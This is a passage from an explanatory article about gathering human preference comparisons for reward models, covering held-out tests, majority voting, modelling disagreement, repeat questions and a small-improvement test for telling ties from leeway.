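None of these alternatives makes comparisons useless. An annotator can make a comparison in about a minute without a theory of her values, and a choice between two actual answers is more concrete than a question about honesty in general. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, for instance because the other gets the facts wrong.

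Developers can also test a reward model on human choices left out of its training. Wu had 8,552 pairs for this test. Wu's results show that it can miss serious damage, but it is still useful for comparing two versions of a model. There is no equally simple way to check whether a values card is accurate, other than asking its owner.

Collecting more judgments also helps in clear cases, if the annotators' errors are independent. When each annotator is right three times in four, the majority of 25 will be right more than 99% of the time. But where people's values leave the answer open, a larger group only measures the split more precisely. If 75% favour the truthful answer, asking another thousand people won't make it the right one for the daughter.

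Training doesn't have to reduce split judgments to the majority view. Some reward models predict the whole range of people's judgments, and others adapt to individual users. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such tools can represent real differences in values. They add that a more elaborate statistical model won't by itself distinguish people with different values from people who have no view, because both groups could produce the same spread of answers.

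Asking some annotators the same questions again would help to show whether they disagree with each other or whether their own answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the questions, though nobody yet knows how many repeats would make a worthwhile difference. If annotators give the same answers weeks later, the split is probably between people. If their answers change, developers could remind them of both considerations and see whether the changes continue.

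A variant of the small-improvement test could then help distinguish leeway from a tie. Suppose an annotator says the two answers about the dead husband are equally good. The developer could remove a clumsy sentence from the truthful answer and show it to her again. If she now prefers the truthful answer to the other one, the two were probably close to equal for her. If she prefers the improved version to the original but still can't choose between it and the other answer, a single score would misrepresent her judgment, and the chatbot would do better to offer the daughter both answers.
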